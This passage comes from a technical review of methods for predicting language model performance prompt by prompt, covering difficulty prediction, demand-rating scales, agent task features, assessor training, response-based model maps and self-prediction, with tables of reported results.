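Truong and colleagues also used the difficulty predictor to train a language model to write new questions of a requested difficulty. For each request, the model wrote 64 candidates, and they kept the one whose predicted difficulty was closest. The average gap between requested and predicted difficulty was about 0.15, but this is weak evidence, because they used the same predictor to select the questions and to measure the gap. In a stronger test on eight models that had played no part in estimating the difficulties,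 abilities measured on the generated questions had a correlation of 0.81 with abilities measured on the original ones.

What makes a question difficult for a language model is less clear. Truong and colleagues suggest that a question's difficulty may largely reflect how much it differs from the model's training text, but they do not test this.

### Rating what a prompt demands

The individual numbers in an embedding have no obvious meaning. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* replaces them with ratings that a person can read. It describes each prompt on 18 scales:

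- eleven for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and keeping track of what other people believe;
- five for knowledge, divided into everyday knowledge and four branches of science and scholarship;
- one for how unusual the task is, and one for how long a competent person would need to complete it.

A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

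The 18 scales run from 0 to 5, where 5 also covers anything higher. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could meet the demand at each step up. On the knowledge scales, the levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. For example, a question about where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moved it while Sally was out of the room might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

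GPT-4o produces the ratings. For each scale, it receives the target prompt and a rubric that defines the levels and gives three examples of each, then reasons step by step and finishes with a number. The distinctions can be fine. In the attention rubric, which Bean and colleagues reprint in full, a question about who wrote a set of boxing rules is at level 2 with four possible answers, but moves to level 3 with eight answers and a longer introduction because there is more to search through.

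To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 examples by hand, with three people on each, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the resulting human ratings. The index of agreement averaged 0.86, where 0.7 counts as good, and was lowest for knowledge of applied sciences, at 0.75. The check would be more convincing if the human raters hadn't worked on the scales.

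The researchers then trained specific assessors for 15 language models on 16,108 prompts from 20 benchmarks. They compared three ways of describing a prompt. One was a random forest that received the 19 numbers, and another was a random forest that received averaged word vectors from GloVe, a method similar to Word2vec. The third was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that read the prompt itself and was fine-tuned, meaning trained further, to predict success. These are the average AUCs:

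| Test prompts | 19 ratings | Averaged word vectors | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned Llama. But they lost much less accuracy on new tasks and benchmarks, where the word vectors did slightly worse than guessing. This fits the explanation that text features let an assessor recognise datasets, while a rating such as "level 4 logical reasoning" means the same thing in any dataset.

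The table exaggerates the ratings' advantage over embeddings in two ways. First, averaged word vectors are a weak form of embedding, so the results don't show how the ratings would compare with modern embeddings like OpenAI's. The fine-tuned Llama is a fairer comparison, and the gap on new benchmarks is about 0.055. Second, the averages give more weight to models with higher scores, and the word vectors did particularly badly for those models. On new benchmarks, the AUC for GPT-4o was 0.826 with the ratings and 0.398 with the word vectors. For Babbage-002, a much weaker model, the AUCs were 0.694 and 0.689.

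All three methods probably benefited from the data cleaning. The researchers removed prompts that GPT-4o judged ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, and prompts on which two grading models disagreed. This reduced the collection from 21,996 prompts to 16,108. An uncleaned benchmark would contain more unreliable marks, which no feature of the text can predict well.

The ratings themselves also did worse on new benchmarks, mainly for reasoning models, whose AUCs were 0.05 to 0.11 lower than on new tasks. The researchers attribute this to the collection's 63 tasks, which cover too few combinations of demands and include too few very hard prompts to show where strong models begin to fail.

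Once the ratings existed, training the assessor took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama. But the 18 scales require 18 calls to GPT-4o for every prompt, so rating a single prompt to screen it before sending it to a model could cost more than just running the model. Fewer scales might be enough, since the six most informative ones gave comparably high accuracy.

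### Scales++ and cheaper ratings

Scales++, by Bean and colleagues, uses ratings on 16 of the same scales to estimate benchmark scores. As described earlier, the ratings let it choose prompts without past results. They also let it predict the results on the remaining prompts. After running the new model on the chosen prompts, it fits one curve for each scale, showing how the model's success falls as the demand rises. It adds imaginary failures at level 20 to make the curves fall. For each remaining prompt, it reads a chance of success from each of the 16 curves and averages them. It then combines these predictions with a weighted average of the results on the chosen prompts.

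Bean and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks with 28,659 prompts in total. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of the estimated overall score. The IRT-based methods learned from the results of 300 earlier models, while Scales++ used none.

| Prompts used | Random sample | Best IRT-based method | Scales++ | Scales++ Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
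| 0.5% | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The ratings reduced the error by a full point with about 70 prompts, but by little or nothing with larger samples. They helped more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. With six recent models, the average error from a 1% sample was 3.5 points with Scales++ and 5.3 with random selection. Neither experiment included a method based on text embeddings. Both measured only overall scores, so the AUCs in *General Scales* are better evidence about predictions for individual prompts.

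Rating all 28,659 prompts on 16 scales took nearly 460,000 calls to GPT-4o over a week. Scales++ Lite avoids this by using a small network to predict the ratings from embeddings made by a Qwen model. Bean and colleagues trained the network on GPT-4o's ratings of 8,000 other prompts, and it then rated the whole collection in under 20 minutes. As the table shows, estimates based on the network's ratings were about as accurate as those based on GPT-4o's, so a good embedding must already contain much of the useful information in the ratings. The ratings may help mainly by selecting which parts of that information the assessor uses.

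### Features of long agent tasks

For a question with a short answer, the prompt contains most of what makes the task hard. This is less true of tasks for agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, an agent receives a description of a real software problem and must find and fix the fault in a large body of code. Hidden tests then check the result. One evaluation run of an agent on this benchmark costs about $350 to $500 on average, so predicting the results could save money.

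Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, compute a task's features from the problem description, the state of the code, the tests and a reference solution. They turn these into an embedding, have a language model rate the task on 15 questions, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easy the result is to verify, or combine the two methods.

Like Truong and colleagues, they predict IRT difficulty as a weighted sum of the features, but they do it in two stages. They first estimate the difficulty $\beta_j$ of each training task $j$ from real results. Then they choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

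$$\sum_j (\beta_j - w \cdot f_j - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $f_j$ is the list of features of task $j$. The first part is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which helps to prevent overfitting when there are many features and few tasks, and $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. In their experiments, this worked better than fitting everything at once.

They tested the method on four coding benchmarks, holding back some of the tasks from each. The table gives the AUCs:

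| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average score only | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embedding | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Ratings | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Both | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| IRT with all the results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The first row uses no information about the task, but it is well above 0.5 because strong and weak agents are pooled. The last row is an upper limit because that IRT model had already seen the results it was predicting. The features cover roughly a third to a half of the gap between knowing nothing about a task and knowing how agents did on it. The remaining gap is much larger than the one Truong and colleagues found for ordinary questions.

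Using all four sources instead of the problem description alone raised the ratings' AUC from 0.786 to 0.845 on SWE-bench Verified, but by only 0.01 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The reference solution mattered most on GSO, where agents have to make programs run faster, and leaving it out reduced the AUC from 0.774 to 0.728. A solution presumably shows how much work an improvement takes, which is hard to tell from a request for faster code.

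Ge and colleagues also trained on three benchmarks and tested on a fourth. The ratings had an AUC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 0.667 for the embeddings, and 0.743 on GSO, compared with 0.724. Combining the two was worse than using the ratings alone. As in *General Scales*, the ratings generalized to new benchmarks better than the embeddings did.

These features are more useful to someone designing a benchmark than to someone using an agent. A designer has the tests and the solution before any agent attempts the task, while a user with a bug to fix normally has only a description and the code.

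### When similar prompts differ in difficulty

"What is 17 × 3?" and "What is 17,483 × 3,926?" are nearly the same text and ask for the same operation, so an embedding would probably put them close together, even though the second is much harder. Conversely, Ling and colleagues warn in a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks that prompts which look different in their text or embeddings may still test similar abilities.

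Evidence is mixed on how often prompts with similar text produce similar results. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work by Charlotte Siska and colleagues, who found that in one of four benchmarks, prompts with similar embeddings tended to have similar patterns of success across models. Pacchiardi and colleagues concluded from their own tests on unfamiliar prompts that embeddings do not reliably capture a general pattern of success.

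Demand ratings catch some of the differences that embeddings are likely to miss. Adding six more options to a four-option question hardly changes its meaning, but it raises the chance that a random guess is wrong from 75% to 90%. Ten simple additions graded as a single question need no more mathematical skill than one addition, but they give the model more chances to make a mistake, and they rate higher on the scale for time required.

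Ratings can also miss differences between prompts because they are coarse. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only 52.3% of the prompts have a unique combination of 16 ratings, compared with at least 84% in each of the other five benchmarks that Bean and colleagues used. If two prompts have the same ratings, an assessor that uses only those ratings must predict the same chance of success for both, even if every past model solved one and failed the other.

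## Training the assessor and applying it to a new model

An assessor learns from examples whose outcomes are known. Each example pairs one past model with one training prompt. The inputs are the features of the training prompt and the model's results on the reference prompts, and the outcome is the model's mark on the training prompt in the response table.

In the invented table, P2 and P3 are the reference prompts, and P4 has a similarity of 0.96 to P2 and 0.60 to P3. If P4 is a training prompt, it supplies three examples:

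| Past model | Result on P2 | Result on P3 | Similarity of P4 to P2 | Similarity of P4 to P3 | Outcome on P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0 |

Each of the other training prompts supplies three more. The similarities change from prompt to prompt, but each model's results on P2 and P3 stay the same.

### The training objective

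Pacchiardi and colleagues train the assessor by searching for the parameters $\varphi$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{i} \ell\big(h_\varphi(g_j, f_i),\, z_{ji}\big)$$

Here $j$ runs over the past models and $i$ over the training prompts. The list $g_j$ holds model $j$'s results on the reference prompts, $f_i$ holds the features of prompt $i$, and $z_{ji}$ is 1 if model $j$ got prompt $i$ right and 0 otherwise. The assessor $h_\varphi$ joins $g_j$ and $f_i$ and outputs an estimated probability that $z_{ji}$ is 1. The loss $\ell$ measures how far that probability is from $z_{ji}$.

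The usual loss for right-or-wrong outcomes is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the assessor predicts a 0.8 chance of success, the loss is 0.22 when the model succeeds and 1.61 when it fails.

For the random division of HELM-Lite, the sum has 18 × 2,400 = 43,200 terms. With 100 reference prompts, each example has 200 inputs if the features are similarities, or 1,124 if they are the shortened embeddings. Every example has equal weight in the sum, so large groups of prompts, such as the arithmetic problems in KindsOfReasoning, have more influence than small ones.

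These examples contain only 18 different lists of reference results, so an assessor can use each list to identify the model it came from and learn the peculiarities of those 18 models, which doesn't help it predict a new model's results.

### Predicting a new model's results

Once the assessor is trained, applying it to a new model takes five steps:

1. Run the new model on the reference prompts and grade its answers in the same way as the past models' answers.
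2. Write the results as a list of 1s and 0s, in the same order as in training.
3. Compute the target prompt's features, such as its similarity to each reference prompt.
4. Join the two lists.
5. Feed the joined list to the assessor, which returns the probability of a right answer.

Steps 1 and 2 happen once per new model, and steps 3 to 5 happen once per target prompt. The assessor doesn't change. The target prompt doesn't need a known answer, because nobody has to grade anything after step 1.

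### Logistic regression and XGBoost

Pacchiardi and colleagues tried two kinds of predictor. The first, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability with the same S-shaped curve as in IRT. They penalized large weights, using either the sum of the squared weights (L2) or the sum of their absolute values (L1). An L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the assessor ignores those inputs.

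XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones, whereas a random forest builds its trees independently. XGBoost was part of the winning combination in six of the nine divisions of the prompts, including all five for KindsOfReasoning. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty was part of the winning combination in the other three, all on HELM-Lite.

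XGBoost's predictions are hard to interpret. *Beyond the high score* (2025), which uses assessors to predict how AI systems perform in a multi-agent contest, points out that such methods don't show how each feature affects the outcome. It also warns that a nonlinear assessor may learn implausible patterns, such as success on easy and hard tasks but failure on those in between.

### Why the two groups of inputs have to interact

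If a logistic regression simply adds up its inputs, the reference results can't affect which prompts it expects a model to fail. Its formula is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c + \sum_k u_k z_k + \sum_k v_k s_k$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance of a right answer, $z_k$ is the model's result on reference prompt $k$, $s_k$ is the target prompt's similarity to that reference prompt, and $c$, $u_k$ and $v_k$ are learned numbers. For a given model, the first sum is the same whatever the target prompt is. A strong model may have a large first sum and a weak model a small one, but this only moves all of a model's predictions up or down together. The second sum alone determines the order of the prompts, and it is the same for every model.

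Such an assessor might estimate a model's overall score well. But AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so deleting the reference results from the trained formula would not change the assessor's AUC for any single model. One-parameter IRT has the same limitation, because it subtracts a prompt's difficulty from a model's ability and so ranks the prompts in the same order for every model.

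The solution is to multiply each similarity by the result on that reference prompt. A simple version with three reference prompts is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1 + 2\,(s_1 z_1 + s_2 z_2 + s_3 z_3)$$

Suppose a target prompt has similarities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 to the reference prompts. Model E got the first and third reference prompts right, so its products add up to 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. The right-hand side is −1 + 2 × 1.1 = 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.77. Model F got the second and third right, so its products add up to 0.5, the right-hand side is 0, and the probability is 0.50. Both models got two reference prompts right, but E's probability is higher because it got the one most similar to the target right.

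For a second target prompt with similarities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, the predictions are reversed:

| Model | Results on the reference prompts | First target prompt | Second target prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1, 0, 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| F | 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The assessor now predicts that the first prompt is easier for E and the second is easier for F, which the additive formula could not predict.

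In this simple version, a failed reference prompt adds nothing, however similar it is to the target. Pacchiardi and colleagues kept the plain similarities as inputs alongside the products, so their assessor could also learn to lower its prediction when the target resembles a prompt the model failed.

Decision trees don't need the products because a tree can first separate models that passed reference prompt 1 from those that failed it, and then, only among those that passed, separate target prompts by their similarity to that prompt. This requires at least two levels of splits. If every tree had only one split, XGBoost would also add up separate effects.

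The winning combinations fit this argument. All three that used logistic regression included the products, but only one of the six that used XGBoost did.

### Choosing a setup by win rate

Pacchiardi and colleagues measured the AUC of each combination of selection rule, prompt features and predictor separately for each validation model. They then calculated each combination's win rate for each model, meaning how often it beat the other combinations, and chose the one with the highest average win rate.

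They didn't simply average the AUCs because some models are much more predictable than others. Suppose one setup beats another by 0.01 on three of the four HELM-Lite validation models but loses by 0.05 on the fourth. The second setup has the higher average AUC because of that one model, even though the first has the higher win rate.

Four validation models is a small number, and KindsOfReasoning had only two, text-davinci-003 and a version of GPT-3.5. Both are weaker than the GPT-4 models used for testing, so the setup that worked well for them may not have been the best one for GPT-4.

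### Summarising a model in fewer numbers

A list of 100 right and wrong marks is only one way to describe a new model. Some alternatives come from research on routing, which means sending each prompt to the available model likely to handle it best. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) also starts from a model's results on a small set of graded prompts, so that a new model can be added without retraining the router. Some versions of its method group similar prompts into clusters. Describing a model by its success rate in each of ten clusters, for example, would take ten numbers instead of 100. Luck on a single prompt would affect each number less, but the description would no longer show how the model's results differ between prompts in the same cluster.

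*EmbedLLM* (2024) learns a short list of numbers to represent each model, much as a text embedding represents a sentence. The aim is to use the same list for several tasks, including routing and predicting benchmark results.

### Comparing what the models wrote

A right-or-wrong mark discards most of what a model wrote. Two models may fail the same question for different reasons, or pass it with very different explanations. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, compare the responses themselves. Their method predicts a benchmark score directly, without predicting individual prompts. It requires the past models' stored responses as well as their scores, and works as follows:

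1. Run the new model on a few prompts that all the past models have answered.
2. Turn every response into a list of numbers. For free text, this is an embedding. For a multiple-choice answer, it is a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others.
3. Calculate the distance between every two models from their responses.
4. Place all the models, including the new one, as points in a space of eight dimensions, so that the distances between the points match the calculated distances as closely as possible.
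5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the past models' benchmark scores from their coordinates, and apply it to the new model's coordinates.

The distance between models $i$ and $i'$ is

$$D_{ii'} = \sqrt{\sum_{q}\lVert x_{iq} - x_{i'q}\rVert^2}$$

where $x_{iq}$ is the list of numbers for model $i$'s response to prompt $q$. With multiple-choice questions, each disagreement adds 2 to the sum, so two models that choose differently on 8 of 16 questions are at a distance of √16 = 4. This counts cases in which both models are wrong but choose different wrong answers, which the marks alone would miss.

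Helm and colleagues call the resulting map of models the data kernel perspective space, or DKPS. Making the map doesn't involve grading the new model's responses, which is useful when grading requires human experts or expensive software.

They also combine the prediction with the new model's plain average on the prompts it has answered:

$$\hat y = \frac{m}{M}\,\hat y_{\text{sample}} + \Big(1-\frac{m}{M}\Big)\,\hat y_{\text{DKPS}}$$

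Here $m$ is the number of prompts answered and $M$ is the number in the benchmark. The plain average gets more weight as $m$ grows, and the formula gives the exact score when the model has answered every prompt.

### How well the map predicts scores

Helm and colleagues tested DKPS on four parts of HELM-Lite: legal questions (LegalBench), medical exam questions (MedQA), translation (WMT-14) and mathematics (MATH). They had results from 93 to 95 models. For each prediction, they left out all other models from the new model's developer, so the map couldn't rely on closely related models. They drew 1,024 random sets of prompts of each size. The table shows the average error on a scale of 0 to 100. "Past average" means predicting the average score of the past models without running the new model. The last column is for predictions that use the ability estimated by IRT along with the map's coordinates.

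| Benchmark | Prompts | Past average | Plain sample | IRT | DKPS | DKPS, IRT and sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 1 | 9.3 | 46.2 | 39.9 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| LegalBench | 16 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| LegalBench | 64 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| MedQA | 1 | 13.1 | 42.9 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| MedQA | 16 | 13.1 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| MedQA | 64 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
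| WMT-14 | 1 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 33.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| WMT-14 | 16 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| WMT-14 | 64 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MATH | 1 | 23.4 | 35.3 | 31.1 | 14.7 | 14.5 |
| MATH | 16 | 23.4 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| MATH | 64 | 23.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 7.0 | 4.2 |

Helm and colleagues report that the method can reduce the number of prompts needed by a factor of more than ten. The largest savings are less impressive than they look. On LegalBench, DKPS with one prompt is slightly more accurate than a plain sample of 16, but so is the past average, which uses no prompts. The results at 16 prompts are better evidence, because DKPS roughly halves the error of a plain sample on LegalBench and WMT-14 and beats the past average by a wide margin.

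On MATH, DKPS is worse than a plain sample with 16 or more prompts. Combining the two doesn't solve this, because the sample gets a weight of only 15% with 64 of the 437 prompts. In a separate test with 16 MATH prompts, giving the sample a weight of 80% reduced the combined estimate's error from 6.8 to 5.7 points. IRT does well on MATH but badly on translation, probably because translation scores are continuous and the IRT formula is for right-or-wrong results.

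The method also needs many past models. With only 20, chosen at random, half of the errors on LegalBench were between 5.4 and 13.4 points, and the largest was about 40. The choice of embedding mattered mainly when there were very few prompts. On one part of MATH, with a single prompt, the best of six embeddings had about 20% less error than the worst, but with 30 or more prompts all six performed about equally well.

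Helm and colleagues also prove that, with enough past models, a simple version of the method beats a plain sample. This version gives the new model the score of its nearest neighbour on the map. The proof assumes that two models' scores differ by at most a constant times the distance between them on the map. As the number and variety of past models grow, the nearest neighbour gets closer and the error shrinks towards zero, while the error of a plain sample of fixed size stays the same.

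The assumption is strong because it implies that two models with identical responses to the chosen prompts have identical benchmark scores. This can't be true for a single multiple-choice question, where dozens of models of different abilities may choose the same option. It is more plausible for a large set of prompts with long answers.

### When the models have answered different prompts

DKPS can compare two models only on prompts that both have answered. In their later paper on sparse tables, Helm and colleagues extend the method to models that have answered different prompts. The idea is to compare responses to similar prompts, and to give a comparison more weight the more similar the prompts are. The similarity between two models is

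$$A_{ii'} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_l k_Q(u_j,u_l)\,k_R(x_{ij},x_{i'l})}{\sum_j \sum_l k_Q(u_j,u_l)}$$

Here $j$ runs over the prompts that model $i$ has answered and $l$ over those that model $i'$ has answered. The function $k_Q$ measures how similar two prompts are, using their embeddings $u$, and $k_R$ does the same for two responses. The formula is a weighted average of the similarity between responses.

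Suppose model A has answered a question about triangles and one about contract law, and model B has answered a different question about triangles. B's question has a similarity of 0.9 to A's triangle question and 0.1 to A's law question. If B's response has similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 to A's two responses, weighting these by prompt similarity gives (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.74. The result is close to 0.8 because the comparison between the two triangle answers gets 90% of the weight.

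The prompt similarity is

$$k_Q(u,u') = e^{-\lVert u-u'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as prompts become less alike. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, only identical prompts count, which gives the earlier method. Helm and colleagues choose $\sigma$ by testing several values on past models. They then convert the similarities into distances, with $D_{ii'}^2 = A_{ii} + A_{i'i'} - 2A_{ii'}$, and make a map as before. The predicted score is a weighted average of the scores of the five nearest past models. They call this map the product kernel perspective space, or PKPS.

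They tested it on 93 models and 18 tasks from HELM-Lite, and on the table of 45 models and 16 tasks that they took from Every Eval Ever. The second collection includes much newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model answered its own random selection of prompts. The table shows the average error in the predicted task scores, in points out of 100:

| Method | HELM-Lite, 1 prompt per task | HELM-Lite, 8 per task | Every Eval Ever, 1 per task | Every Eval Ever, 8 per task |
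|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sample | 29.2 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| IRT | 34.8 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| DKPS | 17.1 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| PKPS | 13.7 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| PKPS and sample | 12.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

One prompt per task requires running the new model on 16 or 18 prompts in total, and eight per task requires 128 or 144. PKPS uses all of these responses to predict each task's score, whereas the plain sample uses only the responses from that task. This explains much of PKPS's advantage with one prompt per task. On HELM-Lite, the plain sample does better than PKPS by the time there are eight prompts per task, but combining the two works better than either alone.

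The errors on Every Eval Ever may be low partly because its tasks are similar. Five of the 16 tasks are difficulty levels of the same mathematics benchmark, so answers at one level are likely to help predict answers at the others. IRT did badly in both collections because the models had few prompts in common, which made it hard to place the models on one scale.

If a model has answered no prompts from a task, PKPS can still predict its score on that task from its responses to other tasks. Helm and colleagues hid about half of the scores and compared PKPS with low-rank matrix completion, which fills gaps in a table of scores using a few underlying patterns. Combining the two methods reduced the average error from 9.6 to 6.9 points for the 45 models from Every Eval Ever. For the 93 HELM-Lite models, the error fell from 10.5 to 10.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

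Neither map shows which prompts the new model will fail. An assessor could take the new model's map coordinates as input instead of its list of marks, but Helm and colleagues use the coordinates only to predict scores.

### Language models as assessors

Most of the assessors described so far receive a prompt as a list of numbers. A fine-tuned language model, like the Llama model in *General Scales*, reads the prompt's text and may have some knowledge of the subject. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict the results of eight language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They trained it on roughly 10,000 graded MMLU results from each model. The predictor receives a prompt, the name of a model, and a question asking whether that model will answer correctly. Its probability of replying "yes" is the prediction.

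In other versions, the predictor also sees the model's answer. Those versions are verifiers rather than anticipative assessors. The table gives the AUCs for predicting the results of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions that were not used in training:

| What the predictor sees | Trained on Llama 3.1 8B only | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Prompt and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
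| Prompt and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

Training on eight models helped in every version. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain in the first row to similarities in which questions are hard for the models. Part of the benefit probably comes from eight times as much training data. When they trained the full-response predictors until further training stopped helping, the eight-model predictor's advantage fell from 0.033 to 0.018.

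In the 2024 study, the specific assessors predicted better than the generic one on familiar kinds of prompt, but the generic assessor was trained on far fewer results from the model being predicted. In this comparison, the predictor trained on eight models had about 10,000 results from Llama 3.1 8B, the same as the specific predictor, plus results from the seven other models.

Xiao and colleagues also tested their predictor on two models that were not in its training data. It had an AUC of 0.876 on Phi-3-mini and 0.877 on Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.853 and 0.876 for predictors trained on those models alone. But its input included the full responses, so it could estimate whether an answer was right with little information about the model that wrote it. A version given only the prompt would have no information about a new model except a name that was not in its training data.

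Another of their experiments suggests how a language model could use reference results. Without training the predictor, they gave it five graded examples from the target model's past results, chosen for their similarity to the current case. This resembles multiplying similarities by results, because the predictor sees how the target model did on the most similar prompts. With Qwen3-32B as the predictor, the AUC rose from 0.833 to 0.862 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.725 to 0.796 for Gemma 3 27B. The smaller Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with the examples than without. The predictor also saw the response, and the examples came from thousands of graded results. With only 100 reference prompts, the closest five would usually be less similar.

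Fine-tuned predictors can also be sensitive to training details. In one test, the number of examples per weight update strongly affected calibration. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of 2.5 percentage points with 16 examples per update and 14.6 points with one, even though the predictor trained with one example per update was right slightly more often.

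### Whether a model is the best predictor of itself

One might expect a language model to be better than an outsider at predicting its own mistakes. If so, the best assessor for a new model would be a fine-tuned copy of that model, and each new model would need its own. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict both their own results and each other's. These are the AUCs:

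| Results being predicted | Input | Predicted by Qwen | Predicted by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | prompt only | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama's | prompt only | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Qwen's | prompt and response | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama's | prompt and response | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted Llama's results at least as well as Llama did. Qwen's advantage was much larger when the predictors could see the responses, probably because Qwen answers more questions correctly (83.5% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 78.3%). Xiao and colleagues found the same general pattern in other models and concluded that language models have little special information about whether their own answers are correct.

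In the table, the two models' AUCs with the prompt only average 0.755 for their own results and 0.743 for each other's. The difference may reflect a small effect, but it is too small to be convincing with only two models.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) argues that tests like this can hide a model's self-knowledge. Models tend to pass and fail the same prompts, so an outside predictor can do well by learning which prompts are generally hard. The paper compares predictors trained on a model's own internal representations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, with predictors trained on another model's. On factual questions where the models' results differed, predictors trained on the model's own representations had an advantage of about 5%.

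An assessor most needs to be accurate on prompts where models disagree, since past models' results already show which prompts are generally hard. The new model's internal representations provide extra information, but using it requires running the target prompt through the model and reading those representations. Users of commercial models usually can't read them because they see only the output text.

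## How accurate the predictions are, prompt by prompt

A generic assessor is worth building only if it predicts better than simpler methods that use part of the same data. In the 2024 study, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared theirs with four alternatives. For the random division of HELM-Lite, the five predictors draw on these results:

| Predictor | Results from the new model | Training results from past models |
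|---|---|---|
| Generic assessor | about 100 | 43,200 |
| Generic assessor with a random reference set | about 100 | 43,200 |
| Reference answers alone | about 100 | none |
| Past models alone | none | 43,200 |
| Specific assessor | 3,000 | none |

"Reference answers alone" is a very small specific assessor trained only on the new model's results on the reference prompts. "Past models alone" treats the results of all the training models as if they came from one model, so it ranks the prompts in the same order for every new model, roughly by general difficulty.

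On familiar kinds of prompt, the specific assessor always beat the generic one, but usually not by much. The generic assessor almost always matched or beat predictors based only on reference answers or only on past models, so combining the two generally helps. The random reference set often did as well as the selected one. Pacchiardi and colleagues plot the AUCs but don't list them, so exact figures aren't available for these comparisons.

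"Matched or beat" is a modest result, because ranking prompts by general difficulty already predicts any model's results fairly well. Where the generic assessor only matches predictions based on past models alone, the new model's 100 answers have not improved the ranking of its prompts.

In KindsOfReasoning, the specific assessor could train on 21,016 results from the model it was predicting, but its AUC hardly changed in most tests when Pacchiardi and colleagues cut this to a random 3,000. The realistic alternative to 100 reference prompts is therefore about 3,000 graded answers.

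The new models in this study, which are now old, were Claude 1.3, 2.0, 2.1 and Instant 1.2; LLaMA 65B and three sizes of Llama 2, all, like the Claude models, from 2023; and four versions of GPT-4 released between March 2023 and January 2024.

### New kinds of prompt

Accuracy generally fell when the test prompts were of a kind missing from the training data. Results remained fairly predictable in two of the seven tests, the arithmetic problems in KindsOfReasoning and the HELM-Lite group that combined common sense, medicine and most of MMLU. AUCs were generally low in the other five. Even specific assessors, which had thousands of results from the model they were predicting, sometimes did poorly.

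No method was consistently the most accurate. The specific assessor often beat the generic one. The generic assessor lost to reference answers alone, past models alone or both in four of the seven tests: causal reasoning; logical, spatial and other reasoning; mathematics; and the common sense and medicine group. In the first three, every method was so inaccurate that being the most accurate meant little.

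Reference answers alone sometimes beat the specific assessor too, even though the specific assessor learns from far more of the test model's results. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the larger training set led the specific assessor to overfit, learning patterns that hold only for the kinds of prompts it was trained on. They also chose each specific assessor's type of predictor using the test model's results on familiar prompts, which they mention as another possible cause.

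### Good order, wrong probabilities

AUC depends only on order, but someone who plans to act on a "90% chance of success" also needs the 90% to be true. The Brier score reflects both. With $p_i$ as the predicted probability for prompt $i$ and $v_i$ as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - v_i)^2$$

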